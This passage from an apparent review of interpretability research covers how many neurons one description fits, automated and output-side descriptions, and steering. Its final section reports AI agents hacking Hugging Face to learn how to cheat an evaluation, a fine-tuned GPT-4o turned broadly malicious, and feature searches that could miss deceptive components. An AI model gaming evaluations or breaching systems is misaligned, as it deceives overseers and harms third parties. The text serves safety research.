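If the model's loss is 2 nats, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. That is more than a thousand times the rise from destroying one function of this kind, so the ablation could destroy over a thousand of them without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

A stricter limit would not help much. If the effect of an ablation varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a researcher would need about 400 million tokens for a rise of 0.00005 nats to be twice its standard error. Even then, the researcher could not tell whether the model had failed badly on a few tokens or become very slightly worse on all of them.

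Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that even if an SAE captured only half of a model's features, or a tenth, replacing the model's internal state with the SAE's reconstruction might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. He also pointed out that a given rise matters more when the loss is already low, and proposed expressing the rise as lost training compute. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The 2.9% rise from the ablation also looks larger on this scale. In early scaling laws for language models, doubling the training compute lowered the loss by roughly 3%, so the ablation would raise the loss nearly as much as halving the compute.

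This arithmetic shows that important functions could be lost without a visible change in the average, but not that weak activations support any. Many rare functions probably involve strong activations, which the ablation keeps. If the chess component fires strongly on sock patterns, its second mode survives. A single weak activation also changes the internal state only slightly, so it would have to combine with others, or later layers would have to amplify it, to raise the loss by 5 nats. The possible damage to reasoning in the Qwen model makes it more plausible that damage can be concentrated, but reasoning is not a rare function, and damage to it is much easier to notice.

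Researchers already compute the loss on every token to get the average, so they could use the same data to look for rare failures. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the function in the example would come up about 100 times. They could list the tokens on which the loss rose by more than 3 nats and check what those tokens have in common. They could then restore the weak activations of one neuron at a time to see which neurons' activations bring the loss back down. If most of the listed tokens came from, say, drug dosages, the researchers would know what the weak activations were for, even if the average loss had hardly changed.

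## How many components can one description cover?

The snow neuron that also responds to dogs is one case where a single description fails. Published estimates of how often this happens range from almost always to rarely.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (Bills and colleagues, 2023) | Whether GPT-4's description accounts for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activation | True of about 1.7% of neurons |
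| A one-layer language model (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) | How well a human rater could interpret a neuron, on a scale from 0 to 14 | Median of 0, meaning the rater had no hypothesis |
| Qwen3-32B (Cammarata, October 2026) | How many jobs a neuron's pole has | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Tigges and colleagues, November 2026) | How many modes a neuron has, and how much each matters to the model | Most have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest |

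Cammarata, now at Goodfire, started the GPT-2 project while at OpenAI, so he is revising a conclusion he helped to establish. He bases the new figures on preliminary audits and warns against reading them as precise. Even if they are right, about 200,000 of the two million poles in a model with a million neurons would have two jobs, or none that anyone understands.

### Why are the counts so far apart?

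The 2023 figure of 1.7% for GPT-2 depends on the quality of the descriptions as well as on the neurons. GPT-4 wrote each description from a few passages, and a neuron with one clear function counted as a failure if GPT-4 missed it. Zhang and Wang treat any description as "a candidate account, not an assumed optimum", so a low score does not rule out a good description. The share of GPT-2 neurons that one good description could cover may therefore be much higher than 1.7%. It could also be lower, since Huang and colleagues found that even the top-scoring descriptions covered only about half of the cases in which the neurons fired.

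Cammarata's estimate is more likely to overstate than understate how many components one description can cover, because he counts a pole as having one main job even if it has small related offshoots, which a description of that job may not cover.

He also counts poles rather than neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons (0.9²). Even these neurons need two descriptions unless the two jobs are related. Counting poles hardly affects the comparison with GPT-2, whose activation function keeps negative outputs small, but it matters for anyone who wants one description per neuron in a current model.

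The models themselves may also have become easier to describe. Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which researchers found the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made architectural changes that newer networks already use, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

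Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been the most confusing, so this result is good evidence that architecture can matter more than a shortage of neurons. But the evidence comes from an image network, and Cammarata decided which neurons were easy to interpret.

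Neuron descriptions seem to work poorly for older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examines AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012. Explanations based on its neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

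Researchers could test whether the difference comes from better models or better methods by applying the 2023 procedure to Qwen3-32B and Cammarata's audit to GPT-2. If the audit also found one main function for most GPT-2 neurons, the models would have changed much less than the table suggests.

### How do researchers find a neuron's modes?

A list of top-activating examples shows which texts activate a neuron. Tigges and colleagues look instead at which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation and how later neurons use its output, because texts that seem unrelated may still involve the same computation. These earlier and later neurons form the neuron's subcircuit, which can differ from one text to another.

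To trace a circuit, researchers have to estimate how much each neuron contributed to a result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain one way to do this. (This is a different Arora from the one who studied word embeddings.) They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which Llama 3.1 8B should continue with "have" and not "has". The procedure has four steps:

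1. Define a result m, here the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.
2. Run the model on the sentence x and on a version x′ with a singular subject, "The secretary near the cars".
3. Give each neuron v the attribution (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v. The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the sentences, and the second is how strongly the result responds to a small change in that activation.
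4. Keep the neurons with the largest attributions, set all the others to their average activations, and check whether the result stays nearly the same.

To calculate the second factor, Arora, Wu and colleagues replace the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations that hold for the sentence being analyzed. They run the final check on the original model.

About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly, and circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of a layer's output instead of its neurons, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. Some of the pessimism about neurons may therefore have come from studying the wrong units.

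Tigges and colleagues cluster the subcircuits of a neuron into modes. This can give a different answer from comparing the texts, as the chess component from earlier illustrates. Chess notation and knitting patterns both mix letters and digits, as in "Nf3" and "k2, p2". Suppose three earlier neurons can drive the component, one for chess moves, one for mixed letters and digits, and one for knitting terms. In a simple version of the method, each firing has a list of three contributions, one from each neuron, and firings with similar lists belong to one mode.

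If the chess neuron supplies 80% of the activation on chess and the knitting neuron supplies 80% on socks, with the letters-and-digits neuron supplying the rest each time, the lists are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.06, so the component has two modes. If the letters-and-digits neuron instead supplies 80% both times, the lists are (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2). Their similarity is 0.94, so the component has one mode, although the texts are the same. It might also have a better description, such as "compact notation that mixes letters and digits", if it also fires on other notation of that kind.

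Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that is "overwhelmingly causally significant". Neurons with more than one important mode had only a few, and they describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

This result supports short descriptions for ordinary purposes, but it groups neurons that have one mode with neurons that also have a rare second one. The Colorado neuron, with its rare Tornado mode, presumably belongs to the second group. A rare mode can look insignificant even if each of its firings has a large effect. Suppose socks account for 1% of the chess component's firings, and each of these affects the output five times as much as a firing on chess. The sock mode then accounts for only about 5% of the component's total effect (0.05 out of 1.04).

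The count also depends on the choice of texts, as testingthewaters objects, since researchers cannot count a mode that never occurs in their sample.

### How well do the new descriptions predict a neuron?

Modes can be counted even if no one can describe them, so Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, when the non-firing passages were random text. That accuracy would not be enough to find the neuron's firings in a large corpus. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, then among 100,000 passages it would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, along with 4,995 that don't. Fewer than 2% of its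 picks would be right. The judge may make fewer false alarms than this, since its errors need not be evenly divided, but accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show how they are divided.

The simulation test is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the model needs. The researchers remove a neuron's activations, which raises the model's loss, and then put back activations that a language model has guessed from the description. The share of the damage that the guesses repair is

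R = (L_removed − L_guessed) / (L_removed − L_ceiling),

where each L is a loss and L_ceiling is the loss when the test restores as much of the damage as it can. For neurons in the high-activation range, Tigges and colleagues recovered 73% of the restorable damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, for example, and at most 0.008 of this was restorable, the guesses would restore about 0.006.

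This score weights mistakes by how much the neuron matters on each token, whereas an ordinary simulation score weights them equally whether or not the model uses the activation. That makes 73% a fairly impressive result for a short text. The missing 27% could have several causes. A description might identify every kind of input correctly but get the activation strengths somewhat wrong, or it might be nearly perfect on one mode and omit another. Researchers would have to calculate R separately for each mode to tell these cases apart.

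The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify what activates the neurons most. But, like other tests on generated texts, it cannot show whether a description leaves out a mode. This test and the simulation both concern strong activations, so they are better evidence about a neuron's main function than about everything it does.

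### Can one description cover an attention head?

The evidence on attention heads is less systematic. One of the best-understood heads is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head makes that word less likely. For example, if a passage mentions Paris and the earlier layers predict "Paris" again, L10H7 makes "Paris" less likely.

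This role can be described in one sentence, but a standard explainer would probably miss it. The affected words can concern any subject, so a list of passages on which the head is active would include cities, surnames, tools and animals. These passages share only a relation between the earlier text and the model's current prediction, which the text alone does not reveal. Someone who compares topics would therefore find the head much more polysemantic than someone who knows what it computes.

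L10H7 also shows why it is difficult to measure a role by removing it. L11H10, a head in the next layer, also suppresses copying. When researchers remove L10H7, the repeated word remains a strong prediction, and L11H10 suppresses it instead. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct, but up to half of its *indirect* effect goes through L11H10. An ablation that lets L11H10 compensate will therefore underestimate L10H7's effect. Researchers could underestimate a mode of a neuron in the same way if another component takes over when they remove the mode.

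*Copy Suppression* finds weaker instances of the same behavior in Pythia, another family of models. But one well-described head is little evidence of how many heads have a single role, and researchers generally think that many heads have several unrelated roles.

### Do SAE features separate the meanings of a word?

SAE features should be easier to describe than neurons, because SAEs are meant to separate what neurons mix. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this with words that have several senses, such as "space" in "The astronauts walked in outer space" and "The space between his teeth".

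Their test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different senses in the other half. They ran GPT-2 Small on each sentence and found which SAE feature was most active on the word. A good SAE should have the same top feature for both sentences when the senses match, and different top features when they don't. Specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different top features.

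Larger SAEs generally did better, but the gains leveled off. Two newer types of SAE, TopK and JumpReLU, were designed to reconstruct a model's states more accurately with fewer active features. Both had lower F1 scores than the standard ReLU type, and TopK had the lowest. So an SAE can improve on the usual technical measures and still be worse at separating meanings. Specificity was higher in deeper layers, where the model has had more opportunity to use the context, and higher in attention layers than in multilayer perceptrons.

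A feature can fail this test without being polysemantic. One that fires on the word "space" in any sense would fail, yet "the word 'space'" describes it completely. Such features seem especially likely fairly early in a model, and Minegishi and colleagues did most of their work on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which is fairly early. The test can also penalize an SAE for having features more precise than dictionary senses. It counts "an open space in the jungle" and the space between someone's teeth as the same sense, so an SAE with separate features for clearings and small gaps would lose a point.

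The test also considers only the most active feature, and by default the researchers trained their SAEs on text from the same dataset as the test sentences. The test is useful for comparing SAEs, but it does not measure what share of features have a single meaning, so it gives no figure to compare with the counts for neurons.

### What counts as one thing?

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron activated by cat faces and the fronts of cars responds to a V shape they share. If so, the neuron always had one meaning, and researchers lacked the right description. A simple test would be to show the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

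Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from related earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would conclude that the neuron responds to unrelated inputs.

The number of jobs this neuron has depends on how its responses are grouped, and either of two rules is acceptable. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither. All three form a single group if each response only has to resemble one other member, but there are at least two groups if every response has to resemble every other in its group.

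Cammarata acknowledges this problem. He says the share of neurons with one job depends on how researchers treat weak activations, how deep the neurons are in the network, and whether researchers count, for example, closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. In the small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers only strong activations. He cares more about why several things share a neuron than about the exact number.

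The answer affects how easily a researcher can find a neuron's other responses. If networks combine unrelated things because they rarely occur together, knowing one of a neuron's responses gives no clue to the others. The chess component is an example if chess and socks are unrelated. If a neuron's other responses are mostly related to its main one, a researcher who knows the main response can look for the others by trying texts with similar spellings, meanings or subjects.

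Short descriptions still omit related inputs that a neuron responds to. Someone who read the description "the letters 'iy'" would not predict that the neuron fires on "do it yourself", and a search for components related to home repair would not find it. Even if Cammarata is right that neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, many of their descriptions are incomplete.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for different properties. It distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to call a component monosemantic:

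- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description can capture its behavior.
- It has one causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A component can meet one of these criteria and fail another. L10H7, for example, seems to have one main causal role, but its inputs have no common subject. The counts in the table also use different criteria. Bills and colleagues tested short descriptions, while Tigges and colleagues looked mainly for causal roles, so both results could be correct even for the same model.

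The paper defines monosemanticity by only two conditions. The component must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. This seems a sensible definition for studying how a model works, but it makes the count depend on the level of detail and does not require the component to have a short description. For someone who searches a model by its descriptions, the third criterion in the list is the important one, whether or not it belongs in the definition.

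Shone and Dunlap instead count individual firings. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed chess on one token and knitting on another, but never both at once, would need two descriptions without adding to the 1%.

Other researchers dispute Cammarata's broader conclusion. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90% estimate, because a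 list of what every part responds to would not explain how the parts work together. Potts's criticism is fair to the essay, which offers preliminary audits, but less fair to Tigges and colleagues' later measurements.

A more specific worry about the 90% figure is that people are good at finding connections. An auditor who is willing to accept offshoots of offshoots could link almost any two subjects. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the figure, and one useful control would be to mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and present them as one neuron. The share of these fakes that auditors accept as having one main job, f, shows how lenient they are. If a share s of real neuron poles have one main job, and auditors always recognize those, the share they report will be

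s + (1 − s)·f.

With a reported share of 90%, the true share would be 86% if auditors accepted 30% of the fakes, and 80% if they accepted half. It would fall to 50% only if they accepted 80% of the fakes.

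## What does a description of inputs omit about effects on the output?

An auditor who finds a connection between all of a neuron's top examples has learned what makes the neuron fire. What the neuron then adds to the model's internal state is a separate fact, because it depends on different weights. In a SwiGLU neuron, two sets of weights read the internal state x and a third set writes to it. Gerstner and Schütze express what the neuron adds as

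SiLU(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out.

The first two factors multiply to give the activation, and w_out is the neuron's fixed vector. So Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

A description of the texts that activate a neuron doesn't tell a reader whether the neuron will raise or lower the model's score for a particular word. A neuron can push the internal state in only two directions, along its vector or exactly opposite to it, however many unrelated inputs activate it. Suppose each unit of activation lowers the score for the word "John" by 0.5, and nothing later in the model alters this. An activation of 4 then lowers the score by 2. An activation of −4 raises it by 2, which multiplies the odds of "John" by e², or about 7.4, so a probability of 10% becomes 45%.

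Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the model's vector for "again". A positive activation therefore makes "again" more likely. Based on the weights, they expected most activations to be positive. But in 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, so the neuron subtracted its vector. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually a different adverb, such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". In another 17.3% of cases both factors were negative, so the neuron added its vector. The strongest of these often occurred where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once".

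This neuron makes "again" less likely in at least two thirds of cases, although someone who looked only at its output vector would call it an "again" neuron. A list of top-activating examples would be no more helpful, because SiLU keeps the double-negative activations small and the largest activations with two positive factors show no obvious pattern. The strongest of these is on "door", followed by "often".

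### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap describe a "John" neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that responds to both password cracking and the Gospels. Its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it promotes "John" through the negative of its output vector.

The neuron's automated description, which never mentions John, comes from the database by Choi and colleagues. They report that their descriptions score about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, so a poor explainer is probably not the main reason for the omission. The descriptions are meant to describe when a neuron fires, and a neuron that helps produce the next word can fire on text that does not yet contain that word.

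To find out what an output vector contributes, a researcher can compare it directly with the model's vectors for words. This works well for the "again" neuron because hardly anything comes after the last layer. An earlier neuron's vector passes through more processing before it affects the output. Shone and Dunlap allow for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". It involves three steps:

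1. Calculate how the final internal state would respond to a tiny change in the internal state at an earlier layer. The table of these responses, one for each pair of coordinates, is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over a large number of positions in many texts, to get a matrix J.
3. Multiply the neuron's output vector w by J, and then by the matrix U that converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

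The result, U·J·w, estimates how much one unit of activation raises or lowers each token's score. The neuron promotes the tokens at the top of the list when its activation is positive and those at the bottom when it is negative.

Shone and Dunlap estimate that these contributions add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This weakens one of the main arguments for calling neurons polysemantic. If the "John" neuron is typical, many neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions have only one, which is useful in unrelated texts. The estimate depends on the lens, which expresses every contribution as words and so might miss any part that does not correspond to a word.

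The input description is just as incomplete when the output is simple. A researcher who searches the descriptions for "John" won't find the neuron. "Promotes the word 'John'" couldn't replace the input description either, because it leaves out whether the neuron also fires when the answer is John Lennon or John F. Kennedy.

Such a contribution is also hard to discover by removing one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Without neuron 2760, the model might well still name the author of the Gospel, and a researcher who checked only the answer would conclude that the neuron did nothing.

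### How do researchers describe the output side?

An explainer can turn these lists of tokens into descriptions, so nobody has to read them by hand. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this for SAE features and neurons in four language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their features fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but it promotes the concept of war. Its inputs alone would suggest a business feature, but combining them with its effect on the output makes it clear that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

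They produced output descriptions in two ways:

- VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that converts the final state into token scores, after the model's usual normalization. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This is similar to the J-lens without the Jacobian, so it ignores all the layers in between.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature forced to a high activation. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose scores rose most on average and the 20 whose scores fell most.

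Both methods cost much less than searching a corpus for activating passages. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, with no text at all.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that, according to the description, should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the researchers steered the feature at four strengths while the model continued each of three neutral openings, such as "I think". They did the same with two other random features. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

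Descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and output descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Huang and colleagues' earlier test of neurons chosen by their input descriptions was consistent with this. Choi and colleagues' descriptions also fit this pattern. They did best of all on the input test, probably because the researchers generated several for each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score.

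Combining the two kinds of information improved results on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on each test. Giving the explainer all the raw data usually worked best on the input test, while joining the finished descriptions end to end worked best on the output test. Asking a language model to merge the descriptions into one coherent summary gave worse results on every test. This suggests that compressing a component's input and output roles into a single account loses some information about each.

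Descriptions still often fail the output test. Scores reached about 66% for SAE features of the internal state, but only 45% to 50% for features of multilayer perceptrons. If the judge guesses whenever a description doesn't help, 66% means that the description helped in about half of the cases, and 45% to 50% means it helped in roughly a fifth. Poor descriptions don't account for every failure, because the test is noisy and some features barely affect the text when researchers steer them.

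### How different are the two descriptions?

For a sample of 100 features in Gemma-2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the description based on activating passages with the one from VocabProj:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| About different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
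| No clear relation | 13% |

For 59% of the features, the output description added information. One feature's passages suggested "references to political events and milestones", while the tokens it promoted were about days, weeks and months. The feature may help supply dates in political news, but a reader could not tell this from either description. The true share of features with different descriptions is probably higher than 59%, because the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests. However, some of the differences may come from vague wording. For example, one unrelated pair is "notable locations, organizations, or events" and "self-reflection, purpose, and generalization", and it is not clear that either describes anything specific.

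Output descriptions can also reveal inputs that a corpus lacks. Neuronpedia lists many features as dead, which means they never fired in its sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 and generated 1,600 prompts for each from its output tokens and descriptions. Among the features of the internal state, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of those of the multilayer perceptrons. In 73% of the successful cases, a prompt with a single word after the usual opening marker was enough. A feature listed as dead can therefore fire on text outside the sample, but these prompts are not much like ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that the features matter in practice.

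Features that respond to a token's position in the text are hard to describe by the words they promote. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, as expected, since it ignores all later processing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not separate the concepts a feature promotes from those it suppresses. This would be a serious problem for the "John" neuron, because a list that combines the two would not show whether the neuron promotes "John" or suppresses it.

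Current pipelines still get a component's effects on the output wrong fairly often. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in *automating interpretability with agents 2* that descriptions from Delphi, an automated tool, fail 38% of the time, and list misidentified output features as one of the four causes.

### What can steering add to a description?

In vision-language models, researchers can ask the model directly instead of using a list of tokens. These models have an encoder that processes the image and a language model that reads the encoder's output. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give the encoder a plain white image, add one SAE feature's vector at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. Its answer, such as "dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches", becomes the feature's description. They tried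 this on Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. They also tested a combined method that steers the feature while the model processes the five images that activate it most.

A description's score is the probability that a picture drawn from it by an image generator activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The table shows the results with the top images hidden outside the region where the feature fired.

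| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a white image | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Top five images | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Steering with the top five images | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Steering alone did worst, but the test scored descriptions on what activates a feature. A description could be accurate about the feature's effect on the output and still score low if other things activate the feature. Even on this test, adding steering improved the descriptions based on top images. Steering with random vectors gave much worse results than steering with the features, so the model was not just producing plausible answers to the prompt.

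Steering also exposes a common mistake in descriptions based on top images. For one feature, the top images produced the description "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced only branches and berries. Birds often sit on branches, so they appear in the top images whether or not the feature responds to them. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in one of their other scores. In InternVL3, 125 of the descriptions from top images named an animal where steering had named a background. Those images had a colored overlay to mark where the feature fired. Hiding the rest of each image instead reduced the number to 19, while adding steering to the marked images reduced it only to 117.

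Researchers often use steering to check a description they already have of part of a language model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives an example from Anthropic's earlier research. The label "transit infrastructure" seemed accurate for one feature because forcing the feature to five times its maximum activation changed Claude's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store from "walk" to "walk across the bridge". The check is necessary because the label comes from activations alone. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts a definition under which a feature represents a concept only if it responds to the concept in the input and changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output.

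The coffee study reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that the results were fragile and depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A researcher who finds one strength at which a coffee feature produces text about coffee has confirmed the label only for that strength and context, and may get a different result elsewhere. Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly address this by using several strengths and prompts. They also chose the strengths so that each changed the model's predictions by a set amount, which makes the comparison between features fairer. But their test gives one result for all twelve texts, so it can't show whether the effect was the same in each.

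Steering a feature at five times its maximum activation also pushes it far outside its normal range. Steering this hard shows what the feature can do to a model, which may not be what it does when it fires by itself.

### Why can the same vector have different effects?

A complete list of what activates a neuron, together with its output vector, would still not determine its effect, because later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. Suppose a later neuron's activation is

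ReLU(s + c − 3),

where s is how much of a vector w the internal state contains and c is the amount of evidence that the text is about chess. In a chess text with c = 4, adding two units of w raises the activation from 1 to 3. In a text with c = 0, adding two units does nothing, since 2 − 3 is negative. Adding four units to that text raises the activation from 0 to 1. So the effect depends on both the context and the strength.

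The J-lens averages over such differences. If one position in a hundred has c = 4 and the rest have c = 0, the average response to a tiny change is 0.01. Based on that average, two units of w should raise the later neuron's activation by 0.02, but they raise it by 2 in chess texts and not at all in the others. A rare effect disappears from an average over many contexts, much as a rare mode disappears from an average embedding.

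It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is some evidence that the problem is limited. Their tests included moving neurons' outputs to different layers. If later layers processed each vector in very different ways, these moves should often change its meaning. But a vector could keep its usual meaning in every layer and still have a different effect in an unusual context.

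In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to have four different effects at four strengths, one of which was to make the model's responses negative in tone. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task, but steer it toward an unrelated third task when added together. Many components are active on every token, and later layers respond to their sum, so even a correct description of each component's effect by itself might not predict what two of them do together.

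Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that ordinary training produces them. He sees no reason to regard the vectors of SAE features as more natural than his own, but accepts that some directions may have consistent effects. It would be more informative to repeat the first experiment with the output vectors of real neurons, at the activations they reach on ordinary text.

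An improved version of the lens already calculates part of what researchers would need to look for context-dependent effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group a layer's internal states into clusters and calculate a separate Jacobian for each. They combine these into a single matrix with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Combining them makes the lens more reliable for typical contexts but loses the differences between clusters. Researchers could multiply a neuron's output vector by each cluster's Jacobian separately to see whether the neuron promotes the same words in every cluster.

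## Do rarely used functions matter for safety-relevant behavior?

Omitting an effect that appears only in unusual contexts matters little to most readers of a description. It matters much more to safety researchers, who worry most about what models do in those contexts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The web text that researchers use to describe components contains almost nothing like this incident.

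The argument that descriptions are unsafe to rely on has four steps:

1. The texts that researchers use to describe components contain few examples of a model behaving dangerously.
2. Explainers write descriptions that fit those texts.
3. If a component contributes to dangerous behavior, its description may therefore not mention this.
4. An auditor who searches the descriptions for words like "deception" or "sabotage" will then overlook the component.

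The second step is well supported, but the first needs a qualification. Ordinary text rarely shows AI systems misbehaving, but it often describes people lying, stealing and seizing power. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported finding features for lying, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability publication. Some features responded both to code with security holes and to abstract discussion of such holes. If a model uses the same features to deceive someone as it does to read about deception, a search for "deception" will find those features.

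So the argument depends mostly on the third step, which could be true for two reasons. A component could have a separate rare mode, like the chess component's response to sock patterns. Or it could do just what its description says, but with dangerous results that nobody would guess from it. Most of the evidence concerns the second possibility and consists mainly of suggestive cases. Only a few studies have directly tested whether features or neurons help find dangerous behavior.

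### What do the persona features respond to in ordinary text?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, investigates why fine-tuning (further, usually brief, training) on one narrow kind of bad data can make a model malicious in general. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

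The researchers looked for the features responsible in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that might elicit malicious answers, and recorded the average activation of each of the SAE's 2.1 million features.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activation had risen the most.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned.
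4. They described the ten features, using top-activating examples from web text and chats, and also listed the words that each feature's vector promotes.

The table lists the ten, numbered by how much their activation rose.

| Feature | What it responds to | Some of the words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions |
| 89 | Satirical advice that encourages unethical or reckless schemes | align, preferably, mission |
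| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| 55 | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | magically, idiot, scheme |
| 340 | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | misuse, dishonest, prematurely |
| 274 | Fan fiction about various franchises | punish, creepy, sinister |
| 401 | Mixed fiction and narration | liberated, rehabilitation, otherwise |
| 249 | Understatement in fiction | casually, harmless, accident |
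| 269 | Scathing reviews | miserable, pathetic, dreadful |
| 573 | First-person reflective prose and dialogue | relish, joy, embrace |

An auditor who searched these descriptions for "toxic" or "unethical" would find two of the ten features. Searching the promoted words as well might add features 340 and 274. But hardly anyone would suspect that a feature for first-person prose makes a model malicious.

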